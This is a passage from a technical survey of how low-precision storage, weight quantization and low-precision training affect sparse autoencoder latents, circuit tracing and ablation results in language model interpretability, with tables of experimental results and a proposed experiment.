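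The 4-bit model itself had broken down, and its activations were close to noise. The SAE reconstructed them accurately with a small set of latents that were active on every input. An SAE can therefore leave most of its dictionary unused when its training data has lost most of its structure. But a cache saved from a working model would have to be very badly damaged to lose that much structure.

Rounding can also silence latents in an existing SAE. Duan tested this with rounded weights. At 6 bits, 62.4% of the active latents in Pythia-70M and 51.3% in Gemma-2-2B kept a correlation above 0.9 with their original activations. Most of the others were degraded but did not fail completely, and still responded to many of the same tokens.

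The training recipe probably affects the number of dead latents more than any viable storage format. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that about 20% of latents were dead in standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Constraining the SAE's weights during training reduced this to almost zero, without using an auxiliary loss or resetting dead latents.

Measuring the effect of storage on offset deaths would take little compute and no SAE training, because these deaths are already present at initialization. A researcher could run one untrained SAE on 100,000 original vectors and their decoded versions, then count the latents that never activate in each set. Models with a high $\gamma$, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold3, would be the most informative.

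## Do circuit claims survive a dictionary trained on compressed data?

Researchers use live latents to explain how a model produces a particular behavior. A circuit is a diagram of such an explanation, showing which latents respond to the input, which latents in later layers they raise or lower, and how those change the output. If a compressed cache changes the dictionary, it may also change the circuit.

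No study seems to have retraced a known circuit with a dictionary trained on a compressed cache. The closest evidence comes from removing single latents in GPT-2 small. When the dictionary is retrained with a new seed, some of the original latents have a match with the same effect on the model's predictions. More of them have such a match after retraining on standardized int4 activations than with a new seed, and fewer do after retraining on naive int4 activations.

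### How latents become a circuit

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, traced how Pythia-70M makes verbs agree with their subjects. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer, and wrote each activation vector as

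$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \varepsilon(x),$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and the error term $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. Each latent and each error term, at each token position, is a possible node of the circuit.

A node belongs in the circuit if changing it changes the output. Marks and colleagues measured this with pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A latent's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the model reads the first input but the latent takes the value $a'$ that it has on the second. Testing every latent separately would be slow, so they estimated the effect from the gradient:

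$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a' - a).$$

Suppose a latent for plural nouns has an activation of 0 on "teacher" and 4 on "teachers". If each unit of activation raises $m$ by 0.3, the estimated effect is 1.2. In their experiments, Marks and colleagues used a more accurate estimate that averages the gradient over ten points between the two values. They kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold, then scored the connections between nodes in a similar way.

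They judged a circuit mainly by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when every node outside the circuit is held at its average value. Fewer than 100 nodes were enough to preserve most of the performance. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits they interpreted in detail explain less. The circuit for sentences like the athlete example has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. Some of its latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the start of the relative clause and help carry information about the subject's number to the end of the clause.

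Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, draw a similar diagram for a single prompt, called an attribution graph. Its latents come from cross-layer transcoders instead of SAEs. In the simplest case, where a latent writes to only one layer, the connection from latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\; d_s^\top J\, e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the first latent's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder direction, and $e_t$ is the second latent's encoder direction. The matrix $J$ describes how a small change at the first point in the model affects the second, with attention patterns held fixed. The full graph is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. Their default settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about a fifth of the explained behavior.

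### Where the cache can enter

A compressed cache affects a circuit through the dictionary trained on it. Training sets the encoder and decoder directions, which determine the latents available as nodes. If retraining splits a latent for plural subjects into two, the circuit diagram has two nodes instead of one.

The labels can change as well. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the texts that activate it most. Yeung compared the top 50 contexts of each original latent with those of its best match. Pairs with a correlation above 0.9 shared 64% to 85% of these contexts, while pairs below 0.5 shared 20% to 27%. In one pair with a correlation of 0.47, the original latent responded to phrases like "rise of" and "increase of", while its coarser match responded to "of" and "fall of". A circuit with the second latent would probably get a different explanation, even if the diagram had the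 same shape.

The weight of every connection also depends on two dictionary vectors, $d_s$ and $e_t$. Suppose retraining rotates each vector to a cosine of 0.9 with its original direction, and the new perpendicular components have no effect on this connection. The weight then falls to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 81\%$ of its original value, which could push a weak connection below the threshold.

Whatever the new dictionary misses goes into the error terms. Yeung's viable formats barely changed FVU on GPT-2, so they should leave the error terms about the same size. Naive int4 raised FVU by 45%, so it would make them larger. Error nodes in an attribution graph have no incoming connections, so the explanation stops there. A worse dictionary can therefore make a circuit less complete without making the rest of it wrong. Marks and colleagues noticed that error nodes generally accounted for less of the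 total effect in circuits from better SAEs.

The remaining steps don't use the training cache. The researcher runs the model on chosen prompts, the SAEs encode fresh activations, and the gradients and output scores come from the live model. Since $\varepsilon(x)$ restores what the SAE misses, inserting the dictionary leaves the output unchanged. The researcher can then test any node by changing it and observing the output, which the software library *circuit-tracer* supports. If removing a latent makes the model choose the wrong verb, that result holds regardless of what data trained the SAE. The risk is that an SAE trained on the compressed cache lacks a latent that would have given a clearer explanation.

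*CLT-Forge* comes closest to tracing circuits from a lossy cache. The library can build attribution graphs from the transcoders it trains on int8 activations. In a run with 65,536 latents per layer, compression reduced the cache of Llama-3.2-1B activations for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Int8 rounding caused a reconstruction error of 12.5%. If that is a relative L2 error, it is larger than the error of standardized int4 on GPT-2. *CLT-Forge* reports graph quality similar to that of earlier transcoders but doesn't compare graphs from compressed and uncompressed caches.

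### Removing one latent at a time

Yeung tested whether matched latents do the same thing in the model. He sampled 300 live latents from the original SAE for layer 6 of GPT-2 small (TopK with $k = 32$ and 12,288 latents, trained for 33 million token-visits). For each latent, he took the 32 new passages that activated it most strongly and subtracted its contribution (its activation times its decoder direction) from the residual stream. He left the rest of the vector unchanged, so the SAE's reconstruction error did not affect the results.

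He recorded how the log-probabilities of the next token changed, then repeated the procedure on the same passages with the latent's best match in each retrained SAE. He defined two latents as having the same effect if their two sets of changes had a cosine similarity above 0.9.

| Retrained on | Match with correlation above 0.9 | Match with the same effect | Same effect, among matches above 0.9 |
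|---|---|---|---|
| identical data | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| smallest step, one value in a million | 73.0% | 79.7% | 94.5% |
| fp16 | 63.7% | 68.0% | 89.5% |
| standardized int4 | 38.7% | 38.7% | 73.3% |
| uncompressed data, new seed (mean of two) | 24.2% | 23.0% | 59.0% |
| naive int4 | 15.7% | 12.7% | 46.8% |

The formats rank in the same order by ablation effect as by correlation. The standardized int4 SAE scores 15.7 points higher than an SAE trained from a new seed, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.5 to 20.8. Shared starting weights favor the int4 SAE in this comparison, as they do in the multiples of the seed floor. Yeung didn't run the ablation test on an SAE with both a new seed and compressed data.

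For standardized int4, the figure is 38.7% in both columns, but the two sets of latents only partly overlap. Of the 116 latents with a correlation above 0.9, about 85 also have the same effect. The other 31 or so have a different effect, and about as many latents have the same effect without reaching the correlation cutoff.

Correlation can miss a difference between two latents' effects because it compares when they activate, not which directions they add to the residual stream. It can also miss that their effects are similar. Correlation covers all the evaluation tokens, while the ablation test uses only the strongest passages, where two latents could act alike even if they differ on weak examples.

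*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) found that latents with similar decoder directions don't always have the same effect on the model's output. Li trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on the image models DINOv2 and SigLIP for about 82 million token-visits, removed a latent from one SAE and its match from another, and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of 512 pairs failed even though the two latents' encoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, as did their decoder directions.

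Li could predict nearly all these results without running the later layers, by comparing what the two latents add to the activations. The relative squared difference is

$$1 + q^2 - 2\,q\,c\,\rho,$$

where $c$ is the cosine of the decoder directions, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two latents' activations across tokens and $q$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. With $q = 1$, $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.9$, the result is 0.29, which is above the limit of 0.25. A pair can therefore fail although both cosines look high. Predicting a pass whenever this number was at most 0.25 gave the wrong answer for no more than 1.3% of pairs in the first test. The same calculation could cheaply screen the latents of a dictionary trained on compressed data before anyone traces a circuit with them.

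Even a low rate of loss per latent adds up in a circuit. With fp16 storage, a latent has a 68% chance of a match with the same effect. If those chances were independent, all five latents in a five-latent circuit would have such a match only 15% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.9% for standardized int4 and 0.06% for a new seed. Latents in a real circuit may have matches more often than this, because strongly active latents reappear more often. But even without compression, few circuits could pass a test that required every node to reappear.

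A node without a close match may still have a partial replacement. Among pairs with a correlation below 0.5, the median cosine between the two effects ranged from 0.41 to 0.55 across conditions, although each condition had only 8 to 40 such pairs. The test also used only one sample of latents from one layer.

### Steering with a class average

Yeung's second causal test adds a vector to GPT-2's residual stream without using any latents. The vector is the difference between the average activations of two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. He compared the effect of a vector computed from compressed activations with that of one computed from the original activations, and measured normal variation by splitting the uncompressed data into halves.

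Naive int4 failed on both tasks in at least 399 of 400 random splits. Its effect differed from the original by 13.7 times the variation between halves on the news task and 2.4 times on the film reviews. The vectors from fp16 and from standardized and rotated int8 and int4 were almost unchanged.

PCA to 256 dimensions also passed on average, differing by about a quarter of the normal variation. However, comparing halves overstates normal variation by about a factor of two, and against the stricter standard PCA failed 51 of 400 splits on the news task. With this same format, only 7.8% of live latents reappeared in a retrained dictionary.

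The two results are compatible because a class average is a single direction, which is much simpler than a dictionary. Averaging over many texts cancels most random rounding error, though it can't restore the ordinary channels that naive int4 rounds to zero. PCA preserves the class average if the classes differ mainly along the 256 components it keeps, even if it discards what many individual latents represent. A storage format that passes a steering test may therefore still be unsuitable for tracing circuits.

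### Are the surviving latents the important ones?

Losing most latents would matter less if the ones a model depends on survived. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) tested this for pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero. Pruning changes the model itself, so it is only an analogy for a compressed cache.

One study trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, before and after pruning. Each SAE trained for 12,000 to 20,000 steps on repeated passes through 1.5 million tokens of text. The study then compared the 100 latents that matched best across the two dictionaries to the 100 that matched worst. Removing a well-matched latent changed the model's output by almost the same amount as removing a poorly matched one. In Gemma 2 2B, the average KL divergence was 0.907 for the well-matched latents and 0.896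 for the others. This 1.2% gap was the largest of six comparisons.

Borobia and colleagues conclude that survival does not predict causal importance, but their method may have hidden a difference between latents that survive and those that don't. They replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus one latent, then compared the output with the original. As described, this comparison includes the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error, which is the same for both groups. With an FVU of 0.36 to 0.41 in the unpruned models, that effect could be far larger than the effect of any one latent. Yeung's method avoids this by subtracting only the latent's contribution from the activation.

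The well-matched latents may also be a poor sample of what the SAEs learned. Fewer than 4% of latents matched across seeds, but 50% to 80% matched between the original and lightly pruned models. Rare latents survived pruning best. If both SAEs used the same seed, their shared starting weights could produce this pattern. A latent that seldom activates gets little training, so it could stay near the same random direction in both dictionaries and be counted as having survived.

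Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents that are stable across training seeds are more important on the whole. But Delisle and Tan found that in some models, most of the latents at the very top of the ablation rankings are unstable, and researchers often choose circuit nodes from there. Together, these results give no good reason to assume that a circuit's nodes are more stable than other latents.

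### Do circuits recur without compression?

Circuits vary even when the dictionary stays the same, so a change in a circuit after compression means little by itself. *CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Gemma-2-2B twice, using different samples of examples. Depending on the task, 58% to 77% of the connections found in either version appeared in both. The steering vectors built from the two versions were nearly identical, with costhe similarities of 0.90 to 0.97, because they average over many latents. Graphs also differ between prompts. For the concepts studied in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), the graphs shared a core of latents that appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent, but varied outside that core.

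Changing the dictionary has a larger effect. In a companion study on language models, *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, with 16,384 latents, $k = 32$ and about 200 million activations. Li then tried to reconstruct one seed's attribution graph from another's. The score is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than an empty graph.

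Matching latents one to one gave a score of 0.22. Writing each latent's direction as a sum of a few directions from the other dictionary raised the score to 0.57. Much of the graph therefore reappears once latents are recombined, which fits the evidence that dictionaries cover similar subspaces.

TopK selection causes a further loss. The score for the part of the graph that connects active latents was 0.85 when Li could use every latent in the other dictionary, but 0.47 when Li used only the latents that were active there. Adding back the tenth of inactive latents closest to the TopK cutoff recovered 73% of the difference, compared with 11% for a random tenth. Small storage errors also mainly affect latents near the cutoff, so they could remove nodes from a graph even when the dictionary still contains the right directions.

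Such changes don't always matter for the output. On a public pair of Pythia-70M SAEs with $k = 16$, trained on 8.2 billion tokens, Li set single latents to zero and predicted the effect on the next layer's latents. The usual graph, which keeps the original set of active latents, had a median error of 74%. A version that reapplied TopK after the change had an error of 12%. But when Li inserted the predicted latents into the model to forecast its choice of verb, the TopK version had almost twice the error of the usual graph. An exact list of active latents is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a circuit explains behavior.

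### Retracing a known circuit

The agreement circuit in Pythia-70M would be a good test case for compression, because Marks and colleagues have published its parts and the model is small. The model has six layers with three sites each, so every condition needs 18 dictionaries. At 512 channels and 200 million tokens, the activations would take about 7.4 terabytes in fp32 and 0.94 terabytes in int4.

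The experiment needs at least four sets of dictionaries, all from the same fp32 master copy:

| Training data | Seed | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| uncompressed | 0 | reference circuit |
| uncompressed | 1 | change caused by a new seed |
| standardized int4 | 1 | the format under test |
| naive int4 | 1 | a format expected to fail |

Comparing the last three with the reference would avoid the advantage of shared starting weights. Running several more seeds would show how much the results vary. The prompts, the rule for choosing nodes and the number of nodes should stay the same, because changing the prompts alone can change a circuit.

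The first step would be to compare the circuits' faithfulness at equal size and the share of the effect that passes through error nodes. If int4 storage left faithfulness unchanged but replaced many latents, the circuit would describe the behavior differently but explain just as much of it. If more of the effect passed through error nodes, the dictionary would be missing something the model uses.

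Comparing the contents of the circuits is harder. Researchers could use Li's sums of a few directions to test whether the connections recur in recombined form. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) groups latents by the texts that activate them, so researchers could compare groups instead of single nodes. People who don't know which cache produced a circuit could then label its groups and check whether it has parts for subject number, clause boundaries and verb form.

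The final check would be to remove the group of latents for clause boundaries from the live model. This should impair agreement across a relative clause much more than agreement in a simple sentence. If it does so for both the original and int4 circuits, the claim about how the model works has survived, even if few latents match one-to-one between the circuits.

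## How does cache precision compare with precision elsewhere in the pipeline?

A pipeline can lose precision in four places: the model's weights, the forward pass that computes the activations, the cache that stores them, and the SAE's training. If one of the others does much more damage than the cache, storing activations at high precision achieves little. Researchers also cite results about one place as evidence about another, so it matters exactly what each experiment changed.

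### A forward pass in bf16

Yeung built one GPT-2 cache with no storage rounding. He ran the model in bf16, saved its layer 6 activations in fp32, and trained the usual TopK SAE on them ($k = 32$, 12,288 latents, 33 million token-visits). Any difference from the original SAE therefore comes from the bf16 forward pass.

| Change to the activations | Relative L2 error | Mean frozen correlation | Agreement |
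|---|---|---|---|
| int8 storage, standardized and rotated | 0.55% | 0.9992 | 53.8% |
| int8 storage, with 8 channels in fp16 | 0.93% | 0.9987 | 50.8% |
| bf16 forward pass, fp32 storage | 0.98% | 0.9982 | 51.2% |
| random noise in every value | 1.00% | 0.9986 | 51.2% |

Running the forward pass in bf16 does about as much harm as a storage format with the same error, and that format needs a quarter of the bytes. The bf16 forward pass does more harm than rounding finished activations to bf16, which left agreement at 55.6%. This is probably because the model rounds its results at every layer, and later layers compute with the errors of earlier ones.

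Over three seeds, the bf16 forward pass retained 49.7% to 51.2% of latents and rotated int8 storage retained 51.6% to 53.8%. The forward pass retained fewer at every seed, by 1.8 to 3.0 points, but three pairs are too few for a sign test to rule out chance. At three times the training budget, with one seed each, the forward pass retained 44.4% and int8 storage 45.3%, which Yeung treats as a tie. Both treatments kept 94.2% of the seed-stable latents at the basic budget. The loss from the bf16 forward pass was small, and it ran 2.21 times faster.

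A researcher who computes activations in bf16 and then stores them in fp32 has therefore already accepted about as much change as 8-bit storage would cause. Doing both should add little. If the two errors are independent, they combine to

$$\sqrt{0.98^2 + 0.55^2} \approx 1.12\%,$$

compared with 0.98% for the forward pass alone. Yeung didn't test this combination on GPT-2. On Pythia-1.4B, every compressed cache came from a bf16 forward pass, but so did the reference, so those results measure only the damage that storage added.

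Whether a bf16 forward pass introduces an error depends on the model. If people normally run the model in bf16, the bf16 activations are the ones it uses, and an fp32 forward pass produces activations that don't occur in normal use. Rounding activations for storage introduces an error whatever precision the model runs in, because the model never computes with the stored copy.

Some engineers round activations much more heavily inside the running model. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* locates the resulting damage by restoring selected latents to their full-precision values. It leaves unchanged whatever the SAE can't reconstruct, so reconstruction error doesn't affect the comparison. The restored values come from the full-precision model, so the method can be used for diagnosis but not as a repair in deployment. The same method could locate damage in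 a cache, since the master copy holds the original values. But the study uses SAEs that are already trained, so it provides no evidence about what a new SAE would learn from the rounded activations.

### The origin of the claim that bfloat16 is harmless

Llama Scope reports using bfloat16 for all activations and computations "without sacrificing accuracy", and cites Gemma Scope as having shown that bfloat16 and float32 activations perform similarly. A reader could easily conclude that the Gemma Scope team trained SAEs on both kinds of activation and compared them.

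Lieberum and colleagues trained all their SAEs in 32 bits and tested bfloat16 only for inference, meaning the use of finished SAEs. They inserted the SAEs into the running language model and measured how much its next-token loss rose at different levels of sparsity, once with the weights of both the SAE and the language model in float32 and once with both in bfloat16. The loss increases were nearly the same at both precisions. They ran this test because circuit analysis may require several SAEs in memory at once.

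The citation therefore describes a finding about weights as one about activations, which is a small change because a model with bfloat16 weights usually produces bfloat16 activations. It also uses a result about inference to justify a training recipe. This matters more because both Gemma Scope curves come from the same dictionaries, which were trained on 32-bit activations.

Their measurements also exclude special tokens, so the test would have missed a failure limited to the start token, which often has by far the largest activations in a text.

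Training on bf16 activations may still be sound. On GPT-2, Yeung's SAE had an FVU of 0.1356 after training on activations from a bf16 forward pass, almost the same as the original SAE's 0.1355. About half of the original live latents had no close match in the new SAE, but changing the seed would have left even more unmatched. This later evidence supports using bf16 activations to train a first dictionary, but the paper that He and colleagues cite does not.

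Their sentence also appears in a description of how they collected activations, so we can't tell from it whether the SAE's weights were in bfloat16 during training. Other projects are more specific. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2 models on medical text, using bfloat16 for computation but keeping the weights in float32.

### Rounding the model's weights

Rounding a weight matrix changes the model itself. If $W$ is the matrix and $E$ the rounding error, the layer computes

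$$(W + E)\,x = Wx + Ex,$$

and the extra term $Ex$ passes through every later layer. A storage error enters only after the model has finished, so it has no chance to grow this way.

Duan measured the effect on existing SAEs with the frozen-dictionary test. For Pythia-70M, Duan used a released SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 4 and 200,000 tokens of text. For Gemma-2-2B, the SAE came from Gemma Scope, with 16,384 latents at layer 12, and the test used 500,000 tokens. Each output channel of a weight matrix had its own scale, and Duan rounded every weight to the nearest level. The table gives the share of live latents with a correlation above 0.9, alongside Yeung's results for naive storage of GPT-2 activations:

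| Bits | Rounded weights, Pythia-70M | Rounded weights, Gemma-2-2B | Rounded cache, GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.1% | 100.0% |
| 7 | 86.3% | 81.3% | not tested |
| 6 | 62.4% | 51.3% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 38.0% | 27.7% | not tested |
| 4 | 14.5% | 12.4% | 36.7% |

The contrast at 6 bits is very large, though the exact gaps mean little because the models and SAEs differ. Results from a second layer of Pythia-70M support the idea that errors grow with depth. With 6-bit weights, 99.95% of live latents stayed above 0.9 at layer 2, compared with 62.4% at layer 4. With 5-bit weights, the figures were 94.7% at layer 2 and 38.0% at layer 4.

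The model also appears to amplify errors in its weights. In Gemma-2-2B, the 6-bit weights had an average cosine of 0.9990 with the originals, or a relative error of about 4.5%, and this lowered the mean correlation of latents to 0.89. Standardized int4 storage on GPT-2 has a larger relative error, about 10%, but its mean correlation was 0.985.

Even 8-bit weights gave mean correlations of 0.981 on Pythia-70M and 0.966 on Gemma-2-2B. If these figures carry over to other models, generating activations with an 8-bit model probably changes the latents more than storing those activations in standardized int4. Naive int4 storage, however, reduced the mean correlation to 0.16 at layer 16 of Pythia-1.4B, below the 0.58 and 0.49 that Duan found with 4-bit weights.

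These results come from frozen dictionaries. No one seems to have retrained an SAE on activations from a model with rounded weights and compared the loss with the variation between random seeds, so the effect on a newly trained dictionary is less certain than the effect on a frozen one.

### Perplexity and damaged latents

Engineers usually accept a quantized model if its perplexity stays close to the original's. In Duan's tests on Gemma-2-2B, 7-bit weights lowered perplexity by 5.6%, which normally counts as an improvement, but 18.7% of live latents dropped to a correlation of 0.9 or less. With 6-bit weights, nearly half of the live latents did, and perplexity rose by 4.0%, though it fell by 3.5% when Duan gave the model more context. No live latent dropped below a correlation of 0.5 at either precision.

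The improvement at 7 bits is hard to interpret. It ranged from 6.3% to 6.7% across five samples of text, so it isn't sampling noise. But the original model's perplexity was 458.5 in the main test, where the context restarted every 256 tokens, and still 46.4 with windows of 2,048 tokens. Duan warns against comparing even the second figure with published benchmarks. Something in the setup may have hurt the model's performance, and mild rounding may have partly offset the harm.

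Duan's main point holds despite this problem. At 6 bits, perplexity changed by about 4%, whether up or down, and no one would expect from a change of that size that half of the latents had degraded.

The latents at risk are mostly those with weak activations. Duan divided Gemma's live latents into four groups by peak activation. With 6-bit weights, 5% of the weakest group stayed above 0.9, compared with 92% of the strongest. A predictor based on four statistics from the original model ranked a surviving latent above a non-surviving one 97% of the time on Gemma and 92% on Pythia.

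Similar statistics are worse at predicting which latents reappear after retraining on a compressed cache, reaching 83% to 84% for Yeung's 4-bit and 6-bit formats on GPT-2. The best single statistic there was mean activation, at about 75%, followed by peak activation, at 71%.

Duan also removed the smallest 16% to 18% of each model's weights, enough to roughly match the perplexity of the 6-bit result. Across latents, the damage from this pruning had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the damage from rounding. Pruning and rounding are different changes, yet they damage nearly the same latents, which suggests that weakly active latents are fragile in general. Labels for strongly active latents are probably the safest to carry over to a compressed model.

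### Studies that report good transfer

Several other studies conclude that SAEs keep working on compressed models. Most of them measure reconstruction, and some test a different kind of compression.

*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a post on LessWrong, tests released SAEs on Gemma 3 models with 8-bit weights and with NF4, a common 4-bit format. FVU barely changed:

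| Model and layer | bf16 weights | 8-bit weights | NF4 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 0.0035 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 24 | 0.0042 | 0.0041 | 0.0044 |

The post checks whether rounding had moved the activations too little to affect the SAE. They moved by 1.1 to 1.9 times the SAE's reconstruction error on the original model, so the change was large enough to matter. The post acknowledges that an SAE can still reconstruct the moved vectors accurately by activating different latents, and it proposes comparing individual latents next.

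An FVU below 0.005 is also a warning sign, because Delisle and Tan found values this low in models where one direction accounts for nearly all the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. If the same is true at these Gemma 3 layers, we can learn little from the flat scores about the rest of the vector.

NF4 raised next-token loss by 2.0% in the 4B model and 2.7% in the 12B model, while Duan's plain 4-bit rounding raised Gemma-2-2B's loss by about 6%. Some of the latents lost under Duan's rounding might therefore survive under NF4.

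Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, discuss quantization and pruning but test only pruning. They removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. For the attention output at Gemma's layer 12, the original SAE preserved the pruned model's predictions slightly better than an SAE trained on the pruned model, with scores of 0.852 and 0.824 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that an old SAE can remain useful after pruning, but it doesn't establish that each latent still responds to the same text.

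Borobia and colleagues also ran official SAEs on pruned models, and their results show why FVU needs a second measure beside it. These are the figures for Gemma 3 1B:

| Pruning | FVU | Active latents per token |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.011 | 11.4 |
| half of the weights, by the Wanda method | 0.024 | 11.0 |
| half of the weights, smallest first | 0.077 | 4.5 |

Wanda chooses which weights to remove based on the size of both the weight and its input. Removing weights based on their size alone left an FVU of 0.077, which still looks acceptable, but more than half of the latents usually active at each token no longer fired.

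*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) reports counts of dead neurons, the units in a model's own MLPs that stay near zero on a whole dataset. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.35% of neurons were dead with 16-bit weights, 23.45% with 8-bit weights and 23.43% with 4-bit weights. Rounding the weights evidently doesn't make many more neurons dead, but a steady count can still be misleading because the live neurons could respond differently. The counts also don't cover SAE latents.

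These studies are consistent with Duan. Only the LessWrong post ran SAEs on a model with rounded weights, and its 8-bit results, like Duan's, show that existing SAEs transfer well at that precision. At lower precision, an SAE can still reconstruct activations while its latents change, much as FVU stayed flat across Yeung's storage formats.

### Training the SAE in low precision

Finally, precision can be reduced in the SAE's own training arithmetic. chanind-goodfire tested eleven combinations of precision on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. The main SAEs used BatchTopK with 32,768 latents, of which an average of 100 were active per token, and each trained on 500 million tokens. Both language models ran in bf16, and their activations went straight to the SAE without being cached.

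The recipes vary the precision of the SAE's weights, its matrix multiplications and the optimizer state. The optimizer, Adam, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g$ and one of its square:

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2.$$

It then changes the weight in proportion to $m / \sqrt{v}$.

The most sensitive test measured reconstruction at the start of a sequence, a position that chanind-goodfire had left out of training. These vectors are about 14 times as long as ordinary ones in Gemma and 55 times as long in Qwen. Here are the Gemma results for nine of the recipes, relative to an SAE trained entirely in fp32:

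| Recipe | Error at sequence starts |
|---|---|
| fp8 matrix multiplications, one scale per matrix | 0.98 times |
| bf16 weights, fp32 optimizer state | 0.99 times |
| fp32 throughout | 1 |
| bf16 weights, bf16 state | 1.22 times |
| bf16 weights, int8 state, stochastic rounding | 2.1 times |
| bf16 weights, int8 state | 23.5 times |
| bf16 weights, int4 state | 24.4 times |
| fp8 matrix multiplications, int8 state | 30.9 times |
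| bf16 weights, fp8 state | 65.7 times |

Apart from the fp32 baseline, each recipe with at least 16 bits of optimizer state had only one run, so the small differences between these recipes mean little, but the jump at 8 bits is far too large to be noise.

Running averages are vulnerable to rounding because they change slowly. If $g^2$ is 50% larger than $v$, the formula raises $v$ by only 0.05%. A format with levels 1% apart rounds the new value back to the old one, and can do so again at the next step. Stochastic rounding avoids this by choosing the upper or lower level at random, with the nearer one more likely. If a value should rise by a tenth of the gap between levels, it moves up a whole level one time in ten, so the result is correct on average.

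Weights can get stuck in the same way. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) calls an update absorbed if adding it leaves a bf16 weight unchanged. Near 0.1, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.0005 apart, so an update of 0.0001 is absorbed. The standard remedy is an fp32 master copy of the weights, where small updates accumulate until they are large enough to appear in bf16. The recipes with fp32 optimizer state include such a copy, which may partly explain why bf16 weights do so little harm there.

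Optimizer state stored in fp8 did worse than state stored in int8, although both use 8 bits. The survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple fp8 formats use only part of their range when storing optimizer state, which may explain the difference.

None of this makes an 8-bit cache risky, because each cached activation is rounded only once. Repeated passes over the cache reuse the same rounded value, so its error doesn't grow. Optimizer state is rounded at every training step, which means about 122,000 times for 500 million tokens in batches of 4,096. Yeung's good results with 8-bit caches therefore don't show that 8-bit optimizer state is safe.

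Compressing the cache saves disk space, while low-precision training saves GPU memory. With 262,144 latents, bf16 weights and int8 state reduced peak memory from 49.6 to 22.5 GiB and cut the time per step by 29%. Stochastic rounding needed no extra memory and added only 1.6% to the time per step in a larger SAE.

### What the probing scores missed

The failure barely affected scores on the standard benchmark, which uses a few latents at a time to classify text on 113 tasks. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Int8 state lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen. These losses are too small to detect, because full-precision SAEs that differed only in seed varied by 0.0056 and 0.0040. A separate test on Gemma, which used the latents to change facts in the model's answers, also found no clear harm from int8 state. Int4 state did cause a detectable loss on the benchmark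 for both models.

Benchmarks like these average over many ordinary tokens, and the failure affects only a fraction of a percent of tokens. On ordinary tokens, the int8 SAE explained 80.6% of the variance, compared with 81.5% for full precision. The harm depends on activations being large, not just unfamiliar. Another class of tokens held out of training had shorter vectors than ordinary tokens, and every recipe's error on them was 0.94 to 1.24 times the full-precision error.

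How much this matters depends on how people use the SAE. Delisle and Tan note that Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope all exclude start markers from training. Researchers who also exclude them from their analysis would never see the failure, but anyone who replaces every activation in a running model with the SAE's output would see it, because nearly every text begins with a start marker.

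Cache experiments could miss a similar problem. Yeung's agreement and FVU figures cover all evaluation tokens together, and he doesn't report separate results for the largest vectors. A format could do well on both measures and still store those vectors badly.

The benchmark scores also don't measure whether low precision changes which latents appear, and chanind-goodfire didn't match latents between recipes. Yeung found that tiny changes early in training displaced about a third of live latents on GPT-2, so low-precision arithmetic would probably displace many as well. The finding that bf16 weights and fp8 multiplications do almost no harm is about dictionary quality, and two dictionaries can be equally good with different latents.

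### Sparsity drift in JumpReLU SAEs

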